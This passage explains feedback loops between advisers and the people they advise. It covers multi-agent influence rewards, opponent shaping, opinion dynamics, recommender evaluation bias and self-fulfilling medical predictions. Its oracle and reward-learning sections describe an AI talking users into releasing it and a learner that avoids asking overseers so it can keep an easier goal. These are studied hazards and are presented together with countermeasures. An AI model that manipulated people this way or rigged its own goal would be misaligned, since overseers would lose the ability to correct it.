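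Suppose the influencer walks or stands still with equal probability. Another agent heads north 90% of the time when the influencer walks and 10% of the time when it stands still, so 50% of the time on average. Each move by the influencer is scored by how far it shifts the other agent's behaviour from its average. Both moves score 0.9 log(0.9/0.5) + 0.1 log(0.1/0.5), or about 0.37. If the influencer walks only 10% of the time, walking scores 1.24 because it causes a larger shift, but standing still scores only 0.03, and the average score falls to 0.15. This average is the mutual information between the two agents' moves, which measures how much knowing one move reduces uncertainty about the other.

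The program calculates the second set of probabilities by replacing the influencer's move with an alternative and recalculating the other agent's response. If the influencer's move also depended on that response within the same step, the causal graph would contain a cycle, and the replacement might have no clear result. Jaques and colleagues therefore split the agents into separate groups of influencers and influencees and had all the influencers act first.

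This arrangement prevents influencees from affecting the influencer within a step, but their moves still change the state of the game, and the influencer may see those changes at the next step.

### Rivers and apples

The researchers tested the reward in two five-agent games where each apple earns one point. In *Cleanup*, apples grow only if some agents clean a river, and an agent can't harvest while it is cleaning. In *Harvest*, apples grow back faster where more of them remain, so greedy picking destroys the supply. In both games, an agent gains in the short run by letting others do the cleaning or hold back from picking. The table gives the group's total score at the end of training.

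| Agents | Cleanup | Harvest |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary learners | 89 | 485 |
| Earlier method that penalises unequal rewards | 275 | 750 |
| Influencers act first | 190 | 1,073 |
| Influence through messages | 166 | 951 |
| Influence predicted with a model of the other agents | 392 | 588 |

In both games, groups in which influencers acted first scored about twice as much as groups of ordinary learners. In one Cleanup run, the single influencer walked only when it was going after an apple, so agents with a poorer view could tell from its movements whether there were any apples to collect.

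Each score comes from the best settings in a random search, run with five random seeds. The Harvest scores exclude runs in which one agent never learned to collect apples, because its failure leaves more for the others and raises the total. In the best Cleanup setting, influencees also got a reward for being influenced, so that result doesn't come from rewarding influencers alone.

Jaques and colleagues acknowledge that an agent may also gain influence in uncooperative ways, such as by blocking another agent's path. Their second experiment guards against this by having agents influence one another through messages. The listeners learn to act only from their rewards in the game, so they can ignore messages that don't help them. Agents that were more influenced by messages also tended to score higher, with a correlation of 0.67 in Cleanup and 0.34 in Harvest.

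This protection depends on listeners who notice when advice stops helping, and on repeated contact, which gives the speaker something to lose by lying. It would be weaker for the driver in Oberman's example, who no longer checks the directions he gets.

### Influence one step later

The message experiment also lets agents influence each other again. A message sent at one step can affect another agent's action only at the next step, so mutual influence doesn't create a cycle in the causal graph.

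In the third experiment, each agent learns to predict the others' next moves from their past moves and its own view of the game. It uses these predictions to estimate how they would have responded if it had acted differently, whereas in the first experiment the training program used the other agents' decision rules directly. An agent gets the influence reward only for agents it can see, because its predictions are less reliable for those out of sight.

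Scores were better in Cleanup and worse in Harvest when mutual influence was restored. The source of the influence estimates also changed, so the comparison doesn't show which direction of influence works best. The reward also covers only the next step, so it wouldn't detect an adviser that changes someone's behaviour gradually over a hundred messages, unless each message had a visible effect of its own.

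### Assuming that the other side does not do the same

Other researchers have made influence one-way by making an assumption about the influencee. Sadigh and others (2016) had a self-driving car choose its plan by assuming that a human driver would respond to it. A driver who edges forward to make the car brake doesn't fit this assumption, because he is trying to influence the car's plan. Oliehoek and colleagues simplify in a similar way by taking other agents' policies as given when they work out how those agents influence one agent's decisions.

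The assumption is easiest to examine in games between learning programs. A naive learner improves its own strategy as if its opponent's strategy would stay the same. In Foerster, Chen and colleagues (2017), *Learning with Opponent-Learning Awareness*, an agent instead anticipates that its opponent will learn. If θ₁ and θ₂ are the two strategies and V₁ is the first player's expected return, the aware player tries to increase

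V₁( θ₁, θ₂ + Δθ₂ )

where Δθ₂ is the opponent's next learning step. That step depends on θ₁, so the aware player can choose a strategy that teaches its opponent something useful. But it calculates Δθ₂ as if the opponent were naive. The opponent learns, in other words, but doesn't try to teach.

Foerster and colleagues tested this in the repeated prisoner's dilemma, where each player gets −1 per round if both cooperate and −2 if both defect. Two naive learners averaged −1.99 each. An aware learner got −1.28 against a naive one, which got −1.54. Two aware learners got −1.04 each and mostly played tit-for-tat, cooperating first and then copying the other player's last move.

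So the assumption worked well in this game even when it was false. When a player went one level further and correctly assumed its opponent was an aware learner, it got −1.17 and the opponent got −1.14, both worse than the scores of two ordinary aware learners.

### The regress

One could continue indefinitely, with each player assuming the other is one level less sophisticated than itself. Willi, Letcher and colleagues (2022), in *COLA*, show that this regress only sometimes settles. In the Tandem game, one of their examples, two players choose numbers *x* and *y*. Their losses are (*x* + *y*)² − 2*x* and (*x* + *y*)² − 2*y*, so each wants the total to stay close to zero and its own number to be large.

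If both players start at 0, their rules give the following first steps. The learning rate sets how far a player moves for a given slope in its loss, and each player assumes the other has the same rate.

| What each player assumes about the other | First step at a learning rate of 0.1 | First step at a learning rate of 1 |
|---|---|---|
| It stays put | 0.200 | 2 |
| It is naive | 0.168 | 6 |
| It assumes its opponent is naive | 0.171 | 14 |
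| One level higher | 0.171 | 30 |

Adding levels of reasoning soon makes no difference at the lower rate, but at the higher rate each level roughly doubles the step, and the sequence has no limit.

Willi and colleagues replace the regress with two equations that must hold together. If *f*₁ and *f*₂ are the players' learning steps, α is the learning rate and ∇ is the slope of a player's loss *L* with respect to its own strategy, then

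f₁ = −α ∇₁ L₁( θ₁, θ₂ + f₂ )

f₂ = −α ∇₂ L₂( θ₁ + f₁, θ₂ )

Each player's step now takes the other's actual step into account. The researchers train two neural networks to satisfy both equations, which can work even when the regress diverges. This brings back the circular form that acting first was meant to avoid, along with one of its difficulties, which is that the equations can have several solutions. Repeated training tended to find similar ones, however.

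Players can overreach even when their assumptions about each other are correct. Two naive learners in the Tandem game settle at a total of 1, which leaves each with a loss of 0 if they started with equal numbers. At a learning rate of 0.1, players who each wrongly believe the other is naive settle at a total of 1.31 and lose 0.41 each. Players at the limit of the regress, whose beliefs are correct, settle at 1.17 and lose 0.20 each. Each still raises its number because this will make the other player lower its own. Earlier researchers had blamed this "arrogant" behaviour on the false assumption, but Willi and colleagues proved that it can persist when the players' assumptions are correct.

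These equations also require each player to know the other's losses and strategy, which no adviser knows about a person. *Model-Free Opponent Shaping* (2022) instead describes a method that learns across many of its opponent's learning updates. According to Willi and colleagues, this method makes no assumption about how the opponent learns.

### What a fixed adviser costs

If the influencer can't be influenced, the result may be simple to calculate but still undesirable. Suppose a person thinks some quantity is 0, an adviser says it is 100, and in each round the person moves 20% of the way towards the adviser's current view.

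| Round | Person, if the adviser is fixed | Person, if the adviser moves equally | Adviser, if it moves equally |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 100 |
| 1 | 20 | 20 | 80 |
| 2 | 36 | 32 | 68 |
| 3 | 49 | 39 | 61 |
| 5 | 67 | 46 | 54 |
| 10 | 89 | 50 | 50 |

If a person's view starts at 0 and moves 20% of the way towards a fixed adviser's view of 100 each time, the person ends at 100. If the adviser also moves 20% of the way towards the person each time, they meet at 50. In general, if the person moves a share *p* of the distance and the adviser a share *q*, the adviser's starting view has a weight of *p* / (*p* + *q*) in the final one. If the adviser moves only 1% of the way while the person still moves 20%, that weight is about 95%, almost the same as if the adviser never moved.

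Whether this matters depends on who knows more. If both started with independent estimates that were equally good, meeting halfway would halve the average squared error, while ending at the adviser's view would discard what the person knew. Even an adviser that knows much more does slightly better by moving a little toward the person's view. If the adviser's average squared error were a quarter of the person's, the best weight on the adviser's view would be 80%, which they would reach if the adviser moved 5% of the way each round. The final average squared error would be a fifth of the person's original, compared with a quarter if the adviser never moved.

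The example is a small case of a standard model of opinion named after the statistician Morris DeGroot. *Networked Information Aggregation via Machine Learning* (2025) describes a network in which each member repeatedly replaces its belief with a fixed weighted average of its neighbours' beliefs. This averaging is a rule of thumb, since someone who reasoned well would notice when a neighbour was only repeating old information.

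Researchers call a group member whose opinion never changes a stubborn agent. If there is only one, and everybody listens to it directly or through others, everybody eventually adopts its view. With two, disagreement can last forever. Suppose that in each round Ann moves 20% of the way towards an adviser fixed at 0 and 20% towards Ben, while Ben moves 20% towards Ann and 20% towards an adviser fixed at 100. Ann settles at 33 and Ben at 67. Acemoglu and others showed in 2010 that people who stay anchored to their initial beliefs can prevent a group from combining its information efficiently. Yildiz, Ghaderi and Srikant, and others later studied the lasting disagreement that stubborn or influential agents can produce.

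### How fast should an adviser listen?

An adviser that listens has a different problem, because some of what it hears is its own advice. Acemoglu, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *How AI Aggregation Affects Knowledge*, add an AI system to the opinion model to study this. The system, which they call an aggregator, forms a weighted average *m* of people's beliefs and mixes it with its own last output *a*:

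a(t+1) = ρ a(t) + (1 − ρ) m(t)

A ρ close to 1 means slow updating. Each person *i* then puts a weight βᵢ on the aggregator's output and the remaining weight on the people around them. Everyone starts with one independent, equally accurate observation, so the best possible consensus is the plain average of the starting beliefs.

People fall short of this average without any AI if they mostly talk to their own group. Suppose a majority is twice the size of a minority, and people are ten times as likely to be linked to someone in their own group as to someone in the other. The majority's starting view then gets a weight of 78% in the final consensus, although the majority holds only two thirds of the information. Next, add an aggregator that gives the two groups their correct weights of two thirds and one third. The formulas in the paper give these weights for the majority:

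| | Both groups put 20% weight on the AI | Majority puts 5% on it, minority 60% |
|---|---|---|
| Fast updating (ρ = 0.1) | 72% | 84% |
| Slow updating (ρ = 0.99) | 67% | 68% |

An aggregator that updates quickly helps when both groups rely on it equally, but does harm when the minority relies on it much more. It then keeps absorbing the majority's current opinion and passing it to the minority, so the minority's own information has little time to spread. An aggregator that updates slowly helps in both cases.

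Acemoglu and colleagues prove a general version of this for the two-group model. They ask whether any training weights would improve the consensus for every pattern of reliance and every degree of separation in a given range. When ρ is below some threshold, meaning that updating is fast, essentially no weights do this, but above the threshold a range of weights does.

The proof of convergence excludes an aggregator that never updates. Such an aggregator would be a stubborn agent, and everyone would end up adopting its view. In this model that need not be bad, because the aggregator's first output is an average of what people believed before it influenced anyone. With the correct weights, a frozen aggregator would lead everyone to the best possible consensus. The fixed adviser in the earlier example was worse for the person because its view did not incorporate hers.

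The model also favours slow updating because it assumes that people receive no new information after the start and that the truth never changes. A summary of opinions about traffic, however fairly weighted, would be useless by the next day. The theorem therefore supports slow updating for questions with lasting answers, but applies less to questions where the aggregator must keep up with events.

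The researchers also consider local aggregators, each trained only on the group with first-hand information about one topic. In their model, these always improve on having no aggregator, because a group's knowledge enters the system without first passing through people who know nothing about the subject.

### Freezing a model

An operator can freeze a deployed model's parameters. This cuts the influence loop that runs through training, but not the one that runs through the model's inputs. A frozen chat assistant still reads its user's replies, so a person who argues with it can change its next answer. This influence is enough to produce the spirals of false belief that Chandra and colleagues simulated.

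A frozen model can't learn from one person's correction to improve its advice to the next. If its advice about a road is wrong, every new driver who asks may get the same advice until the operator changes the model or gives it fresh information. Freezing does let an operator study the model knowing that its parameters will be the same next week. People's reliance on the model can still grow while it is frozen, and the caps and resets that Oberman considered address that problem separately.

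Freezing the adviser may only postpone the loop that runs through training, because the operator can use the logs to train a successor. Foerster and colleagues mention self-driving cars as a natural case, where developers periodically train a new policy on data from the whole fleet and then deploy it to the cars.

A long freeze can even reduce how much people's own views count. Suppose again that the adviser starts at 100 and the person at 0. The adviser stays frozen for ten rounds while the person moves to 89. The operator then releases a successor whose view is halfway between theirs, at about 95. If this cycle repeats, both settle at about 94. If the operator instead releases such a successor after every round, they settle at about 33. The successor gives the person's opinion as much weight as the old model's in both cases, but after a long freeze most of the person's opinion has come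 from the old model.

This result differs from the case for slow updating because the two examples begin with different advisers. In Acemoglu and colleagues' example, the adviser already reflects what people know, and slow updating protects that knowledge. Here the adviser starts with a view of its own, and a long freeze gives that view time to replace what people know. An operator who wants a successor to learn from people's independent judgement needs records from before they took the advice, or from people who never got it.

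### Answers that nobody reads

*Safe Uses of AI Oracles* (Armstrong and O'Rourke, 2017) considers an oracle capable enough to talk its users into releasing it from confinement. The paper proposes a counterfactual oracle, which gets a reward only when nobody reads its answer.

The design works as follows:

1. The operator asks about something measurable, such as a company's profit next quarter, and the oracle produces an answer.
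2. With some small probability, an "erasure event" occurs. The operator never sees the answer, and an automatic system waits for the real outcome and scores the answer against it.
3. Otherwise, the system shuts the oracle down with a reward of zero, and only then does the operator read the answer.

If *I* is 1 when an erasure event occurs and 0 otherwise, *F* is the true value and *o* is the oracle's answer, the reward is

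R = I × S(F, o)

*S* is a proper scoring rule, such as minus the squared error, so an honest estimate gets the highest expected score. The oracle therefore does best by giving the expected value of *F* in a world where nobody reads its answer. It gains nothing from manipulating readers, because it earns no reward when anyone reads the answer. *Modeling AGI Safety Frameworks with Causal Influence Diagrams* (2019) draws this as two copies of the world, one in which people read the answer and one in which they don't, and only the second affects the reward.

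Readers still respond to the answer, so it can be wrong. Armstrong and O'Rourke trained a small neural network to predict the profits of 26 fictional companies. If people read a prediction, the company's profit became 70% of what it would otherwise have been plus 60% of the predicted figure. For a company that would have made 6, the oracle learns to predict 6. The company then makes 7.8, because investors and customers have seen the prediction. An oracle rewarded for accuracy on the answers people read could predict 10.5 and be exactly right, since 0.7 × 6 + 0.6 × 10.5 = 10.5.

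In the experiment, the oracle's error fell to zero only on the answers nobody read. Under the rule for profits, even a perfectly trained oracle would have an average squared error of about 19 on the answers people did read. The oracle can't learn how its advice affects the world because it gets no feedback when people read its answers.

Predicting a world without the advice is an advantage for warnings, because people want warnings to turn out wrong, as the school districts did with their forecasts. *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* (2021) proposes a variant that erases answers only in the imagined world the system uses for planning. The operator then doesn't have to discard real answers, but the result depends on how well the system can model a world without its advice.

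Real erasures have other drawbacks. If one answer in a hundred is erased unread, the oracle learns from only one question in a hundred. The operator must also carry out the relevant test without having seen the answer. For example, an oracle can learn whether a medical treatment works only if somebody still tries the treatment after an erasure. The operator cannot simply ask a second oracle the same question, because the first might then predict what will happen once people have read the second one's answer, and the outcome it predicts would again be influenced by an oracle.

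The design removes the effect of the current answer from the score, but earlier answers can still affect it. Suppose investors read the oracle's forecast for a company in January and bought shares. If an erasure event hides the next forecast in April, the profit that the automatic system measures still reflects those purchases.

Armstrong and O'Rourke's other design, the low-bandwidth oracle, still lets people influence the oracle, but restricts it to a list of answers that its designers consider safe. People always read the answer, so it may still bring about the outcome it predicts. The design also requires an oracle that optimizes only its next answer. Otherwise it might give a series of individually harmless answers that are dangerous together.

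### Rewards that the learner cannot change

Some systems learn their goals from people, which lets people correct them but may also give the systems a reason to influence those people. *Pitfalls of learning a reward function online* (Armstrong, Leike and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of a child who asks a parent whether to become a banker or a doctor, and adopts whichever goal the parent names. In the example, succeeding as a banker is worth 10 and succeeding as a doctor is worth 1, because banking is easier. If the child knows that the mother will say "banker" and the father "doctor", the child can get the easier goal by asking the mother.

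A learning process is uninfluenceable if the goal depends only on facts about the environment, and the learner's experience serves only as evidence about those facts. Formally, let *R* be a possible reward function, *h* the learner's history of actions and observations, and μ a possible environment. There must be a rule, P(R | μ), that fixes the probability of each reward function in each environment, so that for every history

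P(R | h) = Σ P(R | μ) P(μ | h)

where the sum runs over all the environments. The learner's actions can change what it knows about μ, but not which reward function goes with μ. If the parents always agree, for instance, asking either one only reveals what both of them think.

A weaker condition, called unriggable, requires only that the learner's actions can't change its expected reward function, but this isn't always enough. Suppose a coin toss decides whether a chess program plays white or black, and the program can choose before the toss to be rewarded for losing instead of winning. Either way, it is equally likely to be rewarded for a white win or a black win, so the process is unriggable. The program will still choose to be rewarded for losing, because losing on purpose is much easier than winning.

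Armstrong and colleagues show how any learning process can be made uninfluenceable. Suppose someone tells a system to maximise whatever reward function will be in an envelope in an hour. The system can write one itself and put it in the envelope. If the instruction instead refers to the reward function that would have been in the envelope if nobody had switched the system on, writing a new one achieves nothing, because it doesn't change what would have been there.

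The researchers compared ordinary and counterfactual learners in a small grid world, where each move carried a penalty of 0.1. The correct goal was whatever the mother would say, and the counterfactual learner used the answer it would have got by going straight to her.

| What the parents will say | What the ordinary learner does | Its score by its own measure | Its score by the correct goal | Counterfactual learner's score |
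|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mother "banker", father "doctor" (known in advance) | Asks the mother although it knows her answer | 9.5 | 9.5 | 9.9 |
| Both "doctor" (known in advance) | Asks nobody and takes the banker's money | 4.9 | −0.1 | 0.9 |
| Either answer from each parent, equally likely and independent | Asks the father, who is nearer | 5.2 | 2.45 | 5.0 |

The second row is the most relevant to advisers. The ordinary learner predicts that asking would leave it with the harder goal, so it does better by its own measure if it never asks. An assistant trained in a similar way might avoid a question such as "would you rather do this yourself?" But the experiment uses tiny worlds with exact rules and doesn't measure how often a deployed assistant behaves like this.

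The counterfactual construction prevents the system's actions from changing its goal by influencing the person. The system can still affect her in other ways, and she can still tell it facts that help it work out what she would have wanted. But it can't adopt a goal she acquired because of its help. If she learns from an assistant that she enjoys statistics, and wouldn't have found out otherwise, the assistant must keep working towards what she would have wanted without that discovery. Carroll and colleagues raised the same objection to judging a system by the preferences people would have had without it.

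The designers may need to change the goal too, for example when they find they specified it badly. Armstrong and colleagues say that a learning process people can modify while it runs will almost certainly be riggable, so designers who want an uninfluenceable one have to settle a great deal in advance. Even the instruction to ask a parent would need exact definitions of "asking" and "parent". If those definitions were wrong, the designers could correct the system by telling it so only if they had already specified what should count as a correction.

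## How influence loops distort evaluation and how tests can correct for them

Before a new version of an adviser replaces the old one, developers usually test it on old records, then perhaps on simulated users, and then on a small share of real users. After release, they check whether its predictions match what happens. An influence loop can distort each of these tests, because the old version's advice has already affected the records, and the new version may change people in ways the records don't show.

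### Scoring a new version on old choices

In offline evaluation, developers use choices that people made under the old version to estimate how well the new one would do. Suppose half of a service's viewers are hobbyists, who click on a certain chair clip 60% of the time, and half are casual viewers, who click on it 20% of the time. The old version shows the clip to 90% of the hobbyists and 10% of the casual viewers. The new version would show it to everyone, so 40% of viewers would click. A log of 1,000 viewers under the old version looks like this:

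| | Viewers | Saw the clip | Clicked | Clicks divided by the chance of seeing the clip |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hobbyists | 500 | 450 | 270 | 300 |
| Casual viewers | 500 | 50 | 10 | 100 |
| Total | 1,000 | 500 | 280 | 400 |

Of the 500 people who saw the clip, 280 clicked, so a developer who looked only at them would expect a click rate of 56%. The last column shows each group's clicks divided by its propensity, the chance that the old version would show the clip to someone in that group. This gives the correct rate of 40%, or 400 clicks from 1,000 viewers. The method, called inverse-propensity weighting, works the same way as the correction to the patrol records.

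As with rarely patrolled districts, the estimate is less reliable where the old version seldom showed the clip. Three more clicks from casual viewers, which could easily happen by chance, would raise the estimate to 43%. *Choosing the Better Bandit Algorithm under Data Sharing* (Li, Wang and Wang, 2025) cites work by Jadidinejad and others in which more exploration by the existing system reduced the bias in tests on its records.

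Weighting corrects for who saw the clip, but not for how the new version would change people. The 20% click rate comes from casual viewers who saw a chair clip now and then. If the new version showed them one every day, they might come to like chair clips or tire of them. To estimate this from the log, a developer would need records of casual viewers who happened to see chair clips many days in a row. If the old version had a 10% chance of showing a casual viewer a chair clip each day, independent of other days, only one casual viewer in ten billion would have seen them ten days in a row.

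Curmei (2024) points out in *Feedback Driven Dynamics in Socio-Algorithmic Systems* that a recommender could raise engagement by making people's tastes more predictable. An offline test of a new version cannot detect this effect because it relies on an old log, and the new version cannot have changed the tastes behind that log.

### Simulated users

Developers can use simulated users, like those of Chaney and colleagues, to run a loop many times without affecting real people. Pappalardo and colleagues note that other researchers can rerun a simulation from the same starting conditions, but that simulations depend heavily on assumptions and seldom reveal unexpected effects.

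Holzleitner, Leitner and Jannach (2026), in *On the Sustainability of Fairness and Bias Interventions in Recommender Systems*, used a simulation to test whether corrections for popularity bias last. They repeatedly retrained eight recommenders on four datasets of films, music and products, with and without methods that re-rank each recommendation list to adjust how many popular items it contains. They found that these methods can have a lasting effect if their settings are right.

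Each simulated user gets a list of 30 items and picks one at random, with equal probability. The rating comes from a bell curve with a mean of 4 and a standard deviation of 0.3, so fewer than 1 in 2,000 ratings would fall below 3. If re-ranking raises the share of obscure items in the lists from 10% to 40%, their share of the choices also rises from 10% to 40%. If users were half as likely to pick an obscure item as a popular one, that share would rise from about 5% to 25%. The simulation can therefore show that retraining need not undo the correction when people accept whatever the list contains, but it doesn't test whether they would.

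Different assumptions about people can even reverse a result. Curmei built models of several known psychological effects, including mere exposure (people come to like what they see often) and hedonic adaptation (they get used to what they enjoy), and found that simulated users behaved differently under each. Suppose viewers click on chair clips 50% of the time and on gardening clips 55% of the time. If each chair clip raises the chance of a click on the next one by one percentage point, the chance is 70% after 20 clips, and a service that keeps showing chairs does well. If each clip lowers it by one point, the chance falls to 30%, and the same service does badly. Running both models would show developers that their conclusion depends on which effect is stronger, which they would have to test with real viewers.

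According to Dean and colleagues, most simulators also leave out the recommender's effect on the people who make the content. If a new ranking rewards short clips, creators will probably make more of them, but the simulated catalogue will stay the same.

Curmei also describes a test that needs few assumptions about behaviour. It calculates the highest probability with which a user could get the system to recommend a particular item by changing her ratings in permitted ways. If a viewer can't get gardening clips whatever ratings she gives, the restriction comes from the system and not from her choices. But the test covers only what she could make happen in one round, so it doesn't show what she is likely to do over many.

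### Tests that cut the return path

In many tests, the system influences people but their responses don't change the system. For example, a developer may give volunteers recommendations from a frozen copy of the system, or ask a chat assistant a fixed list of questions. Jaques and colleagues deliberately arranged this one-way influence. It makes a result easier to interpret, but the result applies to a system that people's responses don't change.

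In the linear loop of clicks and recommendations, a frozen test would measure only the direct effect, 0.5 clicks for each extra recommendation. If the loop gain were 0.9, the live effect would be ten times as large. A frozen test can also overstate the effect, as in a balancing loop with a gain of −1, where the live effect would be 0.25 clicks, half the measured effect.

The same problem affects tests of chat assistants. In the model of Chandra and colleagues, people become certain of a falsehood because each reply affects what they say next. A sycophancy test made up of single questions records agreeable replies but not this effect, because each exchange ends after one reply. Tests run only at launch also miss any reliance that develops later.

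### Two versions that learn from the same records

The usual test on real people is an A/B test, in which a platform randomly assigns some users to version A and others to version B and compares the results. The comparison is valid only without interference, which occurs when one group's version affects the other group's results. If both versions keep training on everyone's data, each also learns from the choices of the other's users. Brennan, Lin and colleagues (2023), in *Reducing Symbiosis Bias Through Better A/B Tests of Recommendation Algorithms*, call the error from this interference symbiosis bias.

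Suppose version A sometimes tries clips it knows little about, while version B always shows what has done best so far. With no data from the experiment, A's click rate would be 30% and B's 34%, because A's trials often fail. But the trials also reveal good clips. Training on data from A's users alone would add 20 percentage points to either version's click rate, while training on data from B's users alone would add 6. The model of Brennan and colleagues then gives these results:

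| Arrangement | Version A | Version B | A's lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone uses the same version | 50% | 40% | 10 points |
| Half use each, and both train on all the data | 43% | 47% | −4 points |
| Half use each, and each trains only on its own users' data | 40% | 37% | 3 points |
| Assignment by cluster, with 80% of useful data from a user's own cluster | 48.6% | 41.4% | 7.2 points |

The first row shows the comparison the platform wants, which is how the versions would perform if everyone got the same one. In the ordinary A/B test, both versions gain 13 points from the shared data. B benefits from A's trials without taking the losses they involve, so B appears to win even though it is the worse version.

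Brennan and colleagues estimated how large the bias could be by simulating 100 users, 1,000 items and four recommenders that ranged from random to ideal. In the worst cases, the ordinary test exaggerated how often users took up recommendations nearly tenfold. The bias was often lopsided, with one recommender gaining much more from its rival's data than the rival gained in return.

Brennan and colleagues also looked for the bias in a real system. A large platform had boosted recently published content in some countries but not in others. Among the countries without the boost, those whose past viewing overlapped more with that of the boosted countries also watched more newly published content during the experiment. This would be expected if the recommender had learned from the boosted countries which new items were good. However, the evidence is a correlation, which Brennan and colleagues say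 is not fully rigorous, and it doesn't show how large the bias was. Countries with similar tastes might also have taken up the same new hits without shared training data.

Separating the training data removes this interference but gives each version less to learn from. In the example, it restores the right winner but reduces A's lead from 10 points to 3, because halving the data hurts A more than B. This problem is worse for a version with a small share of the users. Li and colleagues add that large platforms run many experiments at once and would have to train and store separate models for each.

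Another method splits both the users and the catalogue, so each version recommends only from its own half of the items. Clustered assignment gives the same version to people who watch similar things, such as those in one country. All three designs reduced the bias in the simulation. At the settings Brennan and colleagues report in most detail, splitting both users and items worked best and clustering worst. Clustering didn't reduce the data available to either version, but its estimates were less precise. The best choice depends on the recommenders and on how clearly users separate into clusters.

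In *Tackling Interference Induced by Data Training Loops in A/B Tests* (2023), Si keeps the shared data but changes how much each record counts when each version trains. Si's example is a version, A, that recommends more long videos than the other version, B. A separate model estimates how likely each record is to come from each version's users. If a record of a long video is four times as likely to come from A's users as from B's, it could count as 0.8 of a record when A trains and 0.2 when B trains. Brennan and colleagues caution that these probabilities may be hard to estimate in practice.

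A platform could also switch everyone between the versions, so that only one is in use at a time. But a viewer may see a product under one version and buy it under the other. Li and colleagues also point out that demand can change for reasons unrelated to the version in use, as it does for umbrellas in a rainy season.

Li and colleagues study when symbiosis bias would lead a company to choose the wrong version. They measure the regret of bandit algorithms, which is each algorithm's total shortfall compared with always choosing the best option. An algorithm that never explores can settle on a poor option, so its expected regret grows in proportion to the number of rounds. In a test where it shares data with an algorithm that explores, its regret stays below a constant, and it appears to be the better one. But if the worse algorithm explores too much, the test still picks the right winner.

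They propose checking for the error while gradually giving more users the apparent winner. In the example, B leads by 4 points at every stage. But as its share of users rises from 50% to 75% and then 90%, the overall click rate falls from 45% to 42.5% and then 41%, because fewer people are using the version that finds good clips. Such a decline suggests that the platform may be expanding the wrong version. The check doesn't require separating any data, but a simultaneous fall in demand could produce the same decline.

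Brennan and colleagues argue that an A/B test should include the loop between each version and its own users, because that loop would exist after release, but exclude the loop between the two versions. Separating the versions' training data helps exclude the second loop, but people also influence one another. Pappalardo and colleagues note that users in a comparison group may respond to the choices of people who got the recommendations. For example, if a navigation service sends half the drivers down a side road, the change in traffic will affect the other half too.

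### Holdout groups

A/B tests compare two versions of a system, so they can miss an effect that both have. If both versions make viewers equally dependent on the feed, the difference between them is zero. For comparison, a platform can keep the system's advice from some people, called a holdout group. They might instead see posts in chronological order or choose from a plain catalogue.

People in the holdout, the group that doesn't receive the advice, miss whatever good it does. With a smaller holdout, fewer people miss out, but the platform can detect only large effects. With 10,000 people in the holdout and many more outside it, a platform can reliably detect a difference of about 1.4 percentage points in a behaviour that roughly half of them show. Detecting a difference half as large takes four times as many people. Even more people must go without advice when it has to be withheld from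 whole groups. A navigation service, for example, would have to withhold its advice from whole towns to measure its effect on traffic.

The holdout also has to last long enough for the loop's effect to build up, which takes longer in a stronger loop. With a gain of 0.4, the effect of a lasting push passes 90% of its final size after three turns. With a gain of 0.9, it takes 22 turns, or about five months if each turn is a weekly retraining. A two-week test would miss most of the effect in the stronger loop, which matters more. The test has to last longer still if people's tastes or skills change more slowly than the model does.

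Recruiting existing users creates another problem, because earlier advice may still affect them. In the experiment on X, people who left the algorithmic feed continued to follow accounts they had found through it. New users make a cleaner comparison, but they may respond differently from long-term users.

### Accurate predictions that harm patients

After releasing a model, developers often check whether its predictions still match what happens. *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* (van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues, 2025) shows how a medical model can harm patients while scoring better on this check.

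Because palliative radiotherapy has side effects, a hospital in one example wants to give it to fewer patients with end-stage cancer. It decides to treat only the patients a model predicts will live longest. This policy denies radiotherapy to patients it would have helped, because fast-growing tumours usually kill sooner but also respond better to radiotherapy.

Suppose a hospital has 100 patients with slow-growing tumours and 100 with fast-growing ones. In the slow group, 70 survive six months with or without radiotherapy. In the fast group, 50 survive that long with radiotherapy and 30 without it. The hospital used to treat everyone, so the model learns to predict six-month survival rates of 70% and 50%, which are exactly right when everyone is treated. The hospital then treats only patients whose predicted chance of survival is above 60%, and 20 more patients in the fast group die within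 six months.

Medical researchers commonly judge such models by discrimination, which is how well they separate patients who will have an outcome from those who won't. The usual measure is the area under the curve, or AUC. For this model, it is the chance that a randomly chosen survivor had a higher prediction than a randomly chosen patient who died, with ties counted as half. Before the change, 70 of the 120 survivors and 30 of the 80 patients who died had slow-growing tumours. The AUC is therefore

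(70/120 × 50/80) + ½ × (70/120 × 30/80 + 50/120 × 50/80) = 0.60

Afterwards, 70 of the 100 survivors and 30 of the 100 patients who died had slow-growing tumours, and the AUC is

(0.7 × 0.7) + ½ × (0.7 × 0.3 + 0.3 × 0.7) = 0.70

The model separates the groups better because withholding treatment has widened the gap between them.

When people act on a model's warnings, its score can instead fall. Suppose that 40 of 100 high-risk patients and 10 of 100 low-risk patients would have a heart attack without treatment. A model identifies the high-risk group, doctors give those patients a medicine, and only 20 of them have a heart attack. The model's AUC falls from 0.70 to 0.60. If the hospital withdrew the model because of the lower score, and similar patients went untreated, 20 more of them would have heart attacks.

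| | AUC before | AUC after | Change for patients |
|---|---|---|---|
| Radiotherapy only for patients with good forecasts | 0.60 | 0.70 | 20 more deaths |
| Medicine for patients at high risk | 0.70 | 0.60 | 20 fewer heart attacks |

A change in AUC alone doesn't show whether a model helped. Van Amsterdam and colleagues show how to work this out in a simple setting, where a hospital used to treat everyone or no one and now treats only one of two groups. Only one group's treatment changes, so a wider gap between the groups' outcomes means either that the group with the better outlook is doing better or that the group with the worse outlook is doing worse. We can tell which from the old policy, because it determines which group's treatment changed. In numerical experiments that didn't assume extreme treatment effects, the researchers found cases where the model did harm while its AUC rose.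 The experiments used no patient data, so they don't show how often this happens in hospitals.

Researchers check calibration less often. Checking it would reveal a change in the radiotherapy example, because the model predicts that 50% of the fast group will survive and only 30% do. But it would also show a mismatch in the heart attack example, where the model helped. van Amsterdam and colleagues prove that in their setting, if a model is perfectly calibrated both before and after deployment, using it has made no difference to outcomes, either because no group's treatment changed or because it changed only where treatment has no effect.

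Retraining would make matters worse. A new radiotherapy model, trained on the untreated patients, would predict a 30% chance of survival for those with fast-growing tumours. This prediction would be perfectly calibrated under the policy in use, and the hospital would continue to withhold treatment. Further retraining would not change the prediction, because the data would contain no treated patients with fast-growing tumours.

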